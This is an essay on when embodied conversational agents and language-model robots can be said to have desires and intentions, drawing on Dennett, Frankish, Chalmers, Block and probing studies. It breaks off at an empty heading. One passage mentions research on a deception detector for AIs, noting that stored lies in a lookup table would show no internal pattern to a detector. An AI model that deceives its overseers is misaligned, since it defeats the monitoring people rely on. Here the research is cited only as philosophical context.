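# When an embodied conversational agent can reasonably be said to have desires, goals and intentions

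## What an embodied conversational agent is, and what it means to attribute a desire to it

An embodied conversational agent is a robot or animated figure with a humanlike body or face that converses with people through speech, gaze and gesture. Such agents guide visitors round museums, answer questions at hospital desks and entertain crowds at fairs. People who meet one readily say that it wants, intends or believes something. Philosophers, psychologists and robot builders disagree about when such descriptions are justified, partly because they disagree about what a desire is.

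*Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*, by Cassell, sets four conditions for an embodied conversational agent. The system must recognise and respond to both verbal and nonverbal input, and produce both kinds of output. It must also handle the mechanics of conversation, such as taking turns, giving feedback and repairing misunderstandings, and it must signal the state of the conversation while adding something new to it. A humanlike face is therefore not enough. A cartoon head that reads out train times fails because it does nothing with its head that a human speaker would do. Some researchers reserve the term for figures on a screen. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026), for example, defines the agent as a lifelike virtual human. The thesis *Embodied agents for long-term interaction* also includes physical bodies in its definition, which fits the robots that now do the same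 work.

### From scripted characters to language models

Cassell's main example was Rea, an animated estate agent on a large projection screen. Two cameras tracked the head and hands of the person in front of it, and a rule-based program ran the conversation. Rea's greetings and offhand remarks came from a component that picked out keywords and returned matching replies. Max, a virtual human from Bielefeld University, became a guide in a computer museum in Paderborn in 2004. Wachsmuth reports in *Embodied Cooperative Systems* that over Max's first seven weeks there, the software linked a visitor's input to a conversational purpose in nearly two-thirds of cases. In the rest, it fell back on stock small talk.

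A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, lets a robot respond to remarks that no scriptwriter foresaw. *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the humanoid robot Ameca, made by the British company Engineered Arts, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer reporters' questions in Geneva in July 2023. *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (IO+, 2026) reports that Dutch researchers have since tried Furhat, a GPT-driven robot whose face is projected onto a translucent mask, with 21 osteoarthritis patients.

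Ameca was still on show in June 2026, at a county fair in California. ABC7 San Francisco's *Talking humanoid robot 'Ameca' makes appearance at San Mateo County Fair* (2026) reported that it could converse live in more than 50 languages. Lingxi X2, a humanoid from the Chinese firm AgiBot, works at Peking University People's Hospital, where it directs outpatients to departments and answers questions about insurance. It is about 1.3 metres tall and looks like a nine-year-old child, according to Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot launches new humanoid robot, starts recruiting commercial allies*. The hospital counted 46,686 interactions over 66 working days up to 30 September 2026, about 707 a day, according to *大型三甲医院AI服务升级探索* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻).

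### What the software, the body and the dialogue each contribute

The software chooses the words and, in some systems, keeps track of a task. Much of it may run outside the robot. In the hospital, Lingxi X2 draws its answers from Afu, Ant's AI medical assistant, and from the hospital's knowledge base. Ameca's maker, Engineered Arts, runs the robot's conversation services in the cloud, and its *Tritium AI* page describes an interface through which the owner sets the robot's personality, knowledge and behaviour. So if such a robot says that it would love to help, the phrase may partly result from a setting the owner chose.

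An embodied agent can signal with its body before it is ready to speak. Rea could nod 200 milliseconds into a person's remark, while a spoken reply took more than a second to plan, and the quick nod kept the conversation from stalling. When a reporter in Geneva asked the robot Ameca whether it intended to rebel against its creator, it rolled its eyes to one side before answering, and viewers took the look for exasperation. Its creator, Will Jackson, told Taylor that the language model took around two seconds to compose a sentence, and that his team had programmed the robot to glance up and away in the meantime so that nobody would think it had frozen. Similar gestures seem to help virtual characters too. Arora and colleagues had 18 people talk to an LLM-voiced character in virtual reality and found that "thinking" gestures, such as tapping fingers on a table, made it seem more lifelike than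 a loading spinner did.

Jackson also told Taylor that language models have no intentions, good or bad. This is a much broader claim than his account of the glance. He knows why the eyes moved because his company programmed the movement, but whether a language model can have intentions depends on what an intention is, and a builder has no special authority on that question.

A body can also mislead people about who is talking. Engineered Arts offers software that lets a human operator speak through its robots, and the company's *Have we cracked AI?* lists fewer mistakes and a better personality among the advantages. In June 2026, a small humanoid called Ego was greeting patients by name in a Milan hospital and asking whether they needed anything. Boursorama's *Un robot avec sourcils et mains, à la rencontre des patients* (2026) explained that an operator was still controlling it remotely,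 with autonomous trials due the following month. Any desire to know how a patient was that day may therefore have been the operator's.

The agent says "I want" in conversation, and conversation also lets the other person test that claim. She can refuse, ask why, or come back an hour later and see whether the agent's behaviour still fits what it said. A single sentence gives her very little evidence of a desire, and a long exchange gives more, though a system that is good at conversation may also be good at sounding consistent.

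### Functions, goals, desires and intentions

Desires, intentions and beliefs are among what philosophers call intentional states, which are mental states that are about something. A patient's belief that the nurse is late and her desire that the nurse should come are both about the nurse, but events make the belief true or false, whereas they satisfy or frustrate the desire. Pain, or a vague unease, need not be about anything. "Intentional" in this sense covers far more than intentions. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2019) quotes the philosopher John Searle's reminder that intending is only one form of intentionality among many. A robot might conceivably have some of these states and lack others.

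When people say that a machine "wants" to do something, they may mean any of several things. The least demanding is that it has a designed function. According to AGIBOT, Lingxi X2 has a touch sensor in its head and automatically nods or shakes its head when someone touches it. The nod serves the designers' purpose and, as the company describes it, is simply triggered by the touch.

A goal is an outcome towards which a system adjusts its behaviour. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has one, because it turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms, whatever caused the change.

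A man in a waiting room who wants a coffee has a desire that works together with his beliefs, for instance that there is a machine in the corridor. It competes with his other desires, such as to hear his name when the nurse calls it. It can also last all morning without his doing anything about it. People disagree about whether this is an elaborate version of what the thermostat has or a different kind of thing, and much of the argument about robots depends on the answer.

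He forms an intention when he decides to get the coffee after his appointment. He can then stop weighing the options and start planning, and he checks whether he has change. He has to resolve any conflict between his intentions, although he can have conflicting desires without any problem.

Engineers have built this last distinction into software. Max runs on a belief-desire-intention architecture, a design that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. The program stores explicit goals, which Wachsmuth calls desires, and several can be active at once. A utility function scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the current intention. The program then searches a library for a plan whose preconditions hold. If a more urgent goal arises, it interrupts the current intention, which resumes afterwards if its conditions still hold. Once a plan succeeds, the program drops the goal it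 served.

This is a fair sketch of how the man with the coffee behaves. But the labels alone don't show that Max has desires, because a programmer could rename its list of desires "pending jobs" without changing anything Max does. Wachsmuth describes Max as rational at least in an "as-if" sense, because of how its programmers built it, and says that artificial systems do not seem to have genuine interests of their own.

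### A receptionist in two versions

Imagine a humanoid receptionist in a clinic. When a patient gets up from her chair, the robot turns its face towards her and says, "I want you to wait here until the nurse comes."

In version A, the robot plays a recorded line when a camera detects that someone has stood up. It plays the same line whether the patient is stretching his legs or getting up because the nurse has just come in. If the patient walks out, the robot does nothing more.

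In version B, an LLM produces the speech, and the software also stores the task of keeping this patient in the waiting area until the nurse arrives. If the first request fails, the system tries other means, such as explaining that the nurse is two minutes away, offering to keep the patient's place in the queue, or alerting a staff member. When the nurse arrives, the system closes the task and stops making requests.

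On a first meeting, both versions say the same sentence to the patient in the same voice, with the same turn of the head. She could tell them apart by refusing to sit down, or by standing up again once the nurse is there, and an engineer could tell them apart by reading the code. As far as the waiting goes, version A has only a designed function. Version B also has a goal, because it adjusts what it does until the outcome comes about. It is harder to say whether version B has a desire as well.

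Version B's language model learned from text by people, who often write "I want", so it might produce those words even without a stored task. Evidence that version B has the task is therefore not enough to show that the sentence reports it. To show that, one would have to test whether changing the task changes what the robot says.

### Four questions that researchers confuse

To attribute a desire to the receptionist is to describe or treat it as having one. Psychologists call the general ability to do this mentalizing. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) define it as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, a wording that 90 per cent of their expert panel accepted. Such an attribution can be mistaken, and the person who makes it may not believe it.

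Suppose the patient sits down again and sends her son a message: "The robot wants me to stay." Thellman and Ziemke separate four questions that one could ask about a case like hers:

- The reality question is whether robots have minds. Does the receptionist really want anything?
- The belief question is whether people think that robots have minds. Would the patient stand by her message if her son challenged it?
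- The attribution question is which mental states people ascribe. She might credit the robot with a wish, or with a plan, or with impatience.
- The intentional stance question takes its name from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Does thinking of the robot in this way help her to foresee what it will do?

They found published work that treats evidence about one of these as evidence about another. In one brain-imaging study, the experimenters manipulated what participants believed about their opponent in a game, and then concluded that participants did not adopt the intentional stance towards the robot. But how people describe a thing's behaviour doesn't always match what they believe about its nature. Adults who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks for stealing his popcorn see an angry duck, but they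 don't think the drawing has a mind. Similarly, a person may explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when an interviewer asks directly.

Surveys of whether people attribute mental states to such agents are hard to interpret. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, participants gave LLMs an average rating of about 59 for traits related to intelligence, such as memory and deciding, and about 12 for traits related to experience, such as happiness and hope. It is unclear whether participants who gave a high score for "deciding" believe that the model really decides things or just find it natural to talk that way. The wording of the survey also matters. Thellman and Ziemke cite an experiment in which respondents, given the choice, preferred to say that a robot had "identified the location" of a box rather than that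 it "knew" where the box was.

Even when these questions are asked separately, their answers may depend on each other. Thellman and Ziemke separate whether the intentional stance is useful from whether the states it attributes are real, though they acknowledge that Dennett's own theory covers both. For a reader who thinks that successful prediction is what makes a desire real, the answer to the first question helps settle the second.

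### Two senses of "reasonable"

The word *reasonable* is similarly ambiguous. Saying that the receptionist wants the patient to wait may be reasonable because the evidence supports it, or because talking that way is useful, whatever the facts about the robot's mind.

Version A shows that a useful attribution of desire need not be true. The patient who thinks "it wants me in my chair" will correctly expect to hear the line again if she stands up, without having to work out how the camera and the recording fit together. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended this kind of shorthand in 1979, arguing that a reasonably brief description of what we know about a machine's state may require mental terms or something like them. That is a good reason to use the words, but it is hardly evidence that a recording wants anything.

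The usefulness of attributing mental states also needs testing, and in 2019 Thellman and Ziemke judged that researchers had largely failed to test it for robots. They proposed borrowing a task from child psychology. A participant watches an object move while the agent is out of the room, then predicts where the agent will look for it. To answer correctly, the participant must rely on what the agent believes rather than on where the object is. This could be surprisingly difficult with robots. Thellman and Ziemke imagine a busy street with one robot that detects objects behind walls and another that cannot see through glass. A pedestrian who assumes both see as humans do will predict their behavior badly, even if both robots have genuine beliefs.

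Attributing a desire to an agent may also be useful to someone other than the person who makes the attribution. A clinic may be glad if patients think its robot receptionist wants something, because those patients are perhaps more likely to stay where they are. The clinic then has a motive to make the robot talk as if it has desires, but that motive doesn't give patients a reason to believe what it says. What would count as a reason depends on what it is to have a desire.

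## The view that attribution is justified when it predicts what the agent does

Interpretationists hold that to have a desire is to behave in ways that make sense given that desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who hold that a being has beliefs and desires if its behaviour, verbal and nonverbal, can suitably be interpreted as rational given those beliefs and desires. One could find out whether the clinic's receptionist wants the patient to stay without examining its internal workings, by observing what it says and does and checking whether assuming that desire helps predict the rest of its behaviour.

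### Three ways to predict what a thing will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. A cook takes the physical stance when she expects soup left on the stove to burn, because she predicts from what is in the pot and what heat does to it. The physical stance works for everything in principle, but nobody could use it to predict a conversation.

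Someone who takes the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will do what its designers built it to do. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails if the clock breaks or is filled with liquid helium, and then you can only predict what it will do from physics.

The intentional stance is for cases where even the design is too complicated to be of practical use in making predictions. Suppose a nurse wants to predict what a man in the waiting room will do next. She assumes that he is rational, then works out what he ought to believe. Following Dennett's rule, she credits him with every truth that is relevant to his interests and that his experience has made available to him. He has sat opposite the coffee machine for twenty minutes, so he knows it is there, though he has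 probably not counted how many people in the room wear glasses. Next she works out what he ought to want. She can assume that he wants basic things such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, and whatever he thinks will get him those things. He has yawned twice and is feeling in his pocket for change, so she predicts that he will go to the machine.

Attributing a false belief requires an explanation of how the agent came to hold it. If a man puts money into a machine that stopped working on Monday, an observer will suppose that he missed the notice. She may also have to assume that he is less than perfectly rational, since Dennett starts from a perfectly rational agent and lowers the standard as circumstances require.

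The nurse has to work out several things at once. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Davidson's version of the problem as solving for a system's beliefs, its desires and the meanings of its words, given the facts about its behaviour. One action is rarely enough to identify them. If the man walks past the machine, he may not want coffee, or he may not have noticed the machine. The rules about what he *ought* to believe help her choose between these explanations, because a man who has faced a machine for twenty minutes has probably noticed it.

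Speech makes much finer attributions possible. Dennett suggests that without it, no one could credit a person with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But he adds that language often forces people to be more precise than their desires are, as when a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The robot receptionist's "I want you to wait here until the nurse comes" is also precise, and some of that precision may come from English rather than from anything in the robot's behaviour.

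Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. In chess, it can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, but it rarely identifies the one the opponent will play. Similarly, it may let you predict which side a politician will take, but not her exact words.

### Why a predictable system would really have desires

If attributing beliefs and desires to a system reliably predicts much of its behaviour, Dennett writes, that system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and there is nothing more to being one. He thinks that any attempt to separate things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as having them would go on for ever or end in an arbitrary ruling.

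On this view, attributing beliefs and desires to something must help us predict what it will do, so not everything qualifies. Dennett excludes a lectern, for example. It behaves exactly like something that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

That reply raises another worry, that the stance may tell us something new about people only because we are too slow to do the physics. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and so never need to think of a stockbroker as wanting anything. If they can do without beliefs and desires, perhaps brokers have them only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which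 a broker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but might not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. What those movements have in common is a fact about the world, which we describe in terms of beliefs and desires. So although we can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards something, its success depends on facts about that thing.

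### Useful fictions and real patterns

Still, critics have suspected that these beliefs and desires are useful fictions. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 sketch in which Dennett described what he saw as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs do not exist, but talk of them is practically indispensable.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, looks for a position in between. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points rather than removable parts of an object. He then defines his own "lost sock centre", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless. He suggests that if we call centres of gravity real but are reluctant to say the same of the lost sock centre, it is because centres of gravity help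 us to represent real forces.

Dennett explains when a pattern is real using a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. He made six copies with different amounts of random noise. Sending a copy dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, a sender can save space by describing the bars and then listing the dots that break the rule. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about ten bits, so a plain list of exceptions saves space only up to around ninety exceptions, and a noisier picture needs a more efficient code. The noisiest copy has so many exceptions that describing the bars no longer makes the description shorter.

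Dennett's next example, John Conway's Game of Life, comes closer to minds. Cells on a grid switch on or off at each tick. A cell with exactly three live neighbours will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly. Some shapes crawl across the grid, and one could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of them (a self-reproducing one would cover around ten trillion cells). Suppose someone programs such a computer to play chess against itself. An observer could calculate the state of every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or she could work out White's best move and predict that the program will make it. The second method will sometimes give the wrong answer, because the program may play badly or a stray shape may collide with the machine. But she can use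 it in her head, and it works only because the grid really is arranged in a way that makes chess a good description of it.

Horoscopes also offer people patterns. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those, only by selling them.

Dennett calls his position mild realism. Two observers might credit the same woman with different beliefs and desires and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, even if one expects her to order steak tonight and the other expects lobster. Each treats the failed predictions as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described what she really wants. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds the extent of his realism unclear and proposes a stricter test, on which a system has a pattern only if a short program could carry out the interpretation. This test would presumably count against any interpretation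 of a robot that needs a separate explanation each time the robot does something unexpected.

### The receptionist from two stances

The clinic's receptionist could have only its recording (version A) or an LLM and a stored task (version B). For each version, the table shows what an observer would predict in three situations if she knew roughly what the robot was built to do, and what she would predict if she assumed that it wanted the visitor to wait.

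| Situation | Version | Prediction from the design stance | Prediction from the intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor walks off | A | It plays the line when she stands up, then does nothing | It calls after her or tries something else |
| The visitor walks off | B | It says something suitable to a person who is leaving | It gives her a reason to stay, offers to keep her place in the queue, or alerts staff |
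| She says the nurse has already come | A | Her words have no effect | It stops asking, or checks |
| She says the nurse has already come | B | It makes a suitable reply | It stops asking if it believes her, and checks if it has reason to doubt her |
| She is deaf | A | It plays the line as usual | Once it has noticed, it tries something other than speech |
| She is deaf | B | It speaks, as it would to anyone | Once it has noticed, it uses a means that doesn't depend on hearing, such as fetching a member of staff |

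For version A, the design stance always gives the right prediction and the intentional stance gives the wrong one. We could keep the attribution by saying that version A really wants to play its recording whenever somebody stands up. The predictions would then be correct, but only because we had copied them from the design, as we did when we attributed to the lectern a desire to stay put.

An observer who relies on version B's design can predict little more than that it will reply suitably. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) makes the same point about chatbots. If you know what a chatbot was built for, you can predict that it will respond appropriately, but to predict what it will say, you have to consider what the input means and treat the system as if it had considered that too.

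An engineer might object that she can predict what version B does from its design, by reading its stored task and its list of fallback measures. To some extent she can, but her description, that it will keep trying to hold the patient there until the nurse arrives, is then very close to the patient's. To foresee whether "she's just been and gone" will close the task, she would also have to credit the language model with some grasp of English. On Dennett's account, having a second way to make the same predictions doesn't make the pattern any less real.

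The robot is imaginary, and a real one might not behave as well. If it kept talking to a man who had handed it a card saying that he was deaf, observers would have to attribute less to it, perhaps a desire to have made the request rather than a desire for him to stay. On this view, the robot's behavior across the whole range of such cases would make the patient right to text her son that it wants her to stay, and she has seen hardly any of them.

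### People who cannot read the code

Papagni and Koeszegi argue that in everyday life, non-experts can understand and predict a complex artificial agent only by treating it *as if* it had intentions. Unlike Dennett, they leave aside whether the intentions are real. They also require that people know what kind of agent they are dealing with before the interaction begins. By that standard, patients who met the remotely controlled robot in the Milan hospital needed to know about the operator.

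"Only" seems too strong. A regular visitor who has noticed that version A repeats itself whenever anyone stands up has learned a rule about its design, and that rule will help her predict what it does better than attributing desires to it would. The argument is more plausible for robots like version B, but it depends on people predicting them better by attributing desires to them. In 2020, Thellman and Ziemke wrote that no research had yet looked at how well people predict robots from assumptions about what the robots perceive.

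Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that people may also credit a machine with a desire without trusting it to act accordingly. Suppose the battery light comes on and a robot vacuum cleaner turns towards the kitchen, where its docking station is. An owner who thinks that the robot wants to recharge and will act sensibly on that desire expects it to go to the dock, and moves the bin blocking the way. By contrast, a pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her but still step back from the kerb, because she thinks that cars can behave irrationally, or that rationality applies only to humans.

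Many researchers measure the intentional stance by showing participants pictures of a robot and asking them to choose between a mental and a mechanical description of what it is doing. Datteri argues that such questionnaires measure whether people attribute mental states to the robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on those states. Without that expectation, people can't use the robot's supposed desires to predict its behavior. A patient who thinks of the receptionist, "it wants me to stay, but it's an idiot," can't predict what it will do when she leaves.

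Datteri also notes that Dennett declines to define rationality. In classical decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Dennett never adopts this theory, and even if he did, one would still have to specify which actions the agent considers and how it values the outcomes. So two people could take the intentional stance towards the receptionist, agree about what it wants, and still predict different actions.

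### What a language model wants when it talks

When an LLM supplies the speech, the intentional stance might reveal different desires from the ones the speech expresses. Frankish tried this stance informally on ChatGPT 3.5, with questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding. The model answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome that day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When asked where a fan of Balzac should go to see the town where he married, it again answered Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these answers only by crediting the model with the belief that Balzac married there. In another trial, it placed the wedding in Paris. Frankish takes such lapses seriously, but still concludes that LLMs have a great many beliefs.

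The intentional strategy attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs. People inform or warn each other because they want something from the exchange, but Frankish argues that an LLM has no needs that informing anyone would satisfy. He compares it with a chess computer, which doesn't play for the company or the thrill, so the simplest assumption is that it just wants to play chess. He proposes that an LLM just wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which a single player receives text from an unknown source and must produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for verse. On this account, ChatGPT's statements to Frankish about Balzac were good moves in the game rather than attempts to inform him.

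If Frankish is right, then "I want you to wait here", coming from a bare LLM, expresses no desire about the patient. But version B is more than a bare LLM. Frankish says we don't treat humans as merely playing the chat game because their speech belongs to a vast web of other behaviour that one desire couldn't account for. Version B's speech is also connected to other behaviour, though far less of it. If the patient goes through the door, the robot alerts a nurse. We could predict this from a desire to keep her in the waiting area, but not from a desire to chat well, since there is nobody left to chat with. Frankish might reply that the robot has no needs. Yet he allows the chess computer a desire to play chess even though it has none either, so within his own approach a lack of needs can't be decisive.

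### Quasi-desires

The philosopher David Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that LLMs are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as desiring it (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). An interpretationist would define desire itself this way. Chalmers defines only quasi-desire this way, because most philosophers don't accept that the right sort of behaviour is enough for desire. He calls his position quasi-interpretivism.

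With this definition, people with different views of desire can agree that version B has a quasi-desire for the patient to stay. They can test that claim with the situations in the table and leave open whether the quasi-desire is also a desire, which the definition allows. Chalmers separately discusses whether the model, the hardware or the conversation has these states.

Which desires and goals we attribute depends heavily on the "appropriate scheme". In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says that when an LLM works with him on a puzzle, it is natural to interpret it as wanting to help solve the puzzle. Frankish would interpret the same behaviour as a move in the chat game. Both interpretations predict useful suggestions about the puzzle, so this might be a case where, as Dennett allows, two patterns fit equally well. An embodied agent offers a better chance of telling them apart, because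 an observer can leave the room and see what it does.

One of Congdon's two complaints is that a single instruction, such as to play a villain, can reverse an LLM's quasi-beliefs. He doubts that anything so easily displaced is a psychological state, and prefers to say that these systems predict and steer. The ease of reversal does limit what a patient can expect of the receptionist, because its apparent desires may last only as long as its instructions. But while the instructions stand, attributing those desires to it may still yield good predictions, which is all that a quasi-desire requires.

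Congdon also complains that quasi-desires are too easy to come by. Chalmers himself acknowledges that they are easy to have, and says that a Roomba with a map can be interpreted as desiring to cross the flat. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and returned stock phrases, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon feels that an LLM differs from ELIZA in more than degree, and the term does not mark the difference.

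### Thermostats and ELIZA

This is a minor problem for Chalmers but a much more serious one for anyone who says that these are real desires. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretationism, which he calls interpretivism, ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely. Dennett openly ascribes them even to the thermostat, which he treats as about the simplest case worth discussing.

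Dennett argues that a thermostat has almost no beliefs. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so at most it "believes" that something is too high or too low. He then imagines giving it eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without alteration, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about heat and about this room. He sees no single point at which a mechanism becomes a believer.

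The same test applies to version B. Its stored task, to keep something somewhere until something happens, could equally apply to parcels at a collection desk. Its language model ties it more closely to the clinic, since the robot can mention queues and nurses and respond when a patient says she feels faint. Version B would therefore rank well above the thermostat, though it is hard to say how far above.

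Dennett's position still has a difficulty. He excluded the lectern because the intentional stance gave us no predictive power that we lacked, and Frankish reports a similar general principle, that we should take the stance only when it yields predictions the other stances can't feasibly provide. But anybody can predict a thermostat's behavior from its design, so by that rule the thermostat should be excluded too.

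Perhaps an interpretationist should deny that a thermostat has desires. "It turns the heating on below 20 degrees" is already as short as any description in terms of wanting, so the thermostat fails the compression test however clever or slow the observer is. It would still have a goal. Datteri, drawing on the psychologist John Anderson's method of explaining behaviour as well adapted to its environment, notes that one can say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room within a range of temperatures without implying that it desires this. The boundary between goals and desires would then be vague, because mental vocabulary can shorten a description by a little or a lot, but not every device with a switch would count as having desires.

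ELIZA is a similar case to version A. If it wanted to know about your mother, it should be puzzled when you describe her as a retired teacher and, two lines later, as a ship. But ELIZA only matches keywords, so it will carry on as if nothing were wrong. Attributing the desire to ELIZA predicts that it will ask more questions and very little else. That is a reason to doubt the attribution, even if people typing to ELIZA have often found it irresistible.

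Critics imagine a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table and is as predictable from the intentional stance as any person, and they deny that it wants anything. Dennett expects that any system versatile enough to be this predictable would in practice need a rich internal organisation, because the number of situations it must handle grows explosively. But he still treats behaviour as primary, and holds that an internal state represents something only through its part in regulating that behaviour. Others think this order is wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine an LLM's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act before asking whether it has beliefs, desires and intentions.

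## The view that desires require the right internal states

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that looks up all its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that starts with everything said so far and again prints the next line.

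Nobody could build this machine, since a table covering ten turns would need about 10³⁰ replies even if a patient had only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn. But Block wanted to know whether the right behaviour would be enough for a mind in principle, and his example has persuaded many philosophers that it would not. If the table ran the clinic's receptionist, the robot would ask a patient to wait, answer her objections and stop asking once she said that the nurse had come, just as version B would. Yet nothing inside it would keep track of the patient, and if anyone wanted her to stay, it would be the programmers. Each reply is stored separately, so rewriting the reply to "I'm leaving" would not affect the reply to "I'm off".

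Interpretationists may have a way to exclude the table. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini suggest that even an interpretationist would not attribute desires to a lifelike marionette, because the puppeteer's thoughts explain each movement. In the same way, if people wrote the table line by line, their thoughts explain its replies. But in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a table that stores a language model's outputs for a set of inputs. No person thought about those replies, so the marionette rule doesn't exclude this table unless the language model has a mind of its own. Smith and colleagues point out that examining the table's internals would not help detect its lies, because the stored lies would presumably share no pattern. Someone looking inside it for desires would have the same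 problem.

### A state with a content and a role

According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a nurse who wants a patient to stay has an internal state with the content that the patient stays, and this state plays the causal role of a desire. A belief that the patient is staying has the same content but a different causal role. A nurse with that belief may go and see to someone else, whereas a nurse with the desire will go over and talk to the patient when she reaches for her coat. Philosophers call this view representationalism. Eric Schwitzgebel estimated in 2011 that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it for belief.

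*AI Wellbeing* quotes three conditions from Fodor's 1987 account. Beliefs and desires must be open to semantic evaluation, beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or not. They must have causal powers. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them. For example, someone who wants the patient to stay and thinks that news of the nurse will persuade her will usually pass on the news.

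The entries in Block's table have meanings, and each causes the machine to print it. But the entries never combine to produce a plan, so everyday psychology isn't true of them.

### What a language model represents

Goldstein and Levinstein set two tests for whether an LLM has desires: it must have internal states that represent the world, and it must be disposed to act in ways that fit those states. They test for representation by examining the model's activations, the patterns of activity that arise as it processes text, rather than the text it writes. Philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another, so Goldstein and Levinstein work through the main theories.

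Informational theorists such as Fred Dretske hold that a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. To look for such information, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict some fact from a model's activations alone. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Their probes predicted from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, if representing something means carrying information about it, nothing in particular prevents LLMs from representing the world.

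However, if the activations merely recorded the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules could reconstruct the board even though the model never used it. Fodor's causal condition excludes this case because it requires the state to help produce the system's behaviour. Li's team edited the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. More recently, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM, writes verse and found that it activates features for rhyming words before it writes the line that leads up to them. Goldstein and Levinstein count the causal condition as met.

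Fodor also required internal states to interact roughly as they do in everyday reasoning, and the evidence for this is more mixed. Li's team trained a model on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. It handled games with the fourth opening just as well, so memorising games could not explain its performance. But other researchers have suggested that the model chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this may make the model behave less like something with a psychology, but they still think that LLMs meet the condition well enough.

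On structural theories, a representation must mirror the relations between the things it represents, as a map mirrors the distances between towns. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples of only north and east, GPT-3 could also identify south and west, which suggests that its concepts of direction were already related in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein judge that LLMs meet this condition too. They add that structure alone can't determine what a state represents, because different things may share the same structure.

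Teleosemantic theorists think that what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do. A state in a toad's brain represents small, dark, moving things because responding to them helped earlier toads catch flies. Training adjusts an LLM's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this close enough to natural selection, even though the adjustments, unlike mutations, aren't random. It is less clear what training selects the model's internal states to represent. One might say their function is to predict the word "nurse", not to keep track of nurses. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. This is plausible for Othello, where the legal moves depend on the board.

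Some critics think that a system trained only on text can't represent the world at all, because it has never perceived anything. Even if they are wrong, having a desire takes more than representing the world. The Othello model represented the board well enough to make legal moves, but none of this evidence suggests that it wanted to win.

### Whether an LLM acts on what it represents

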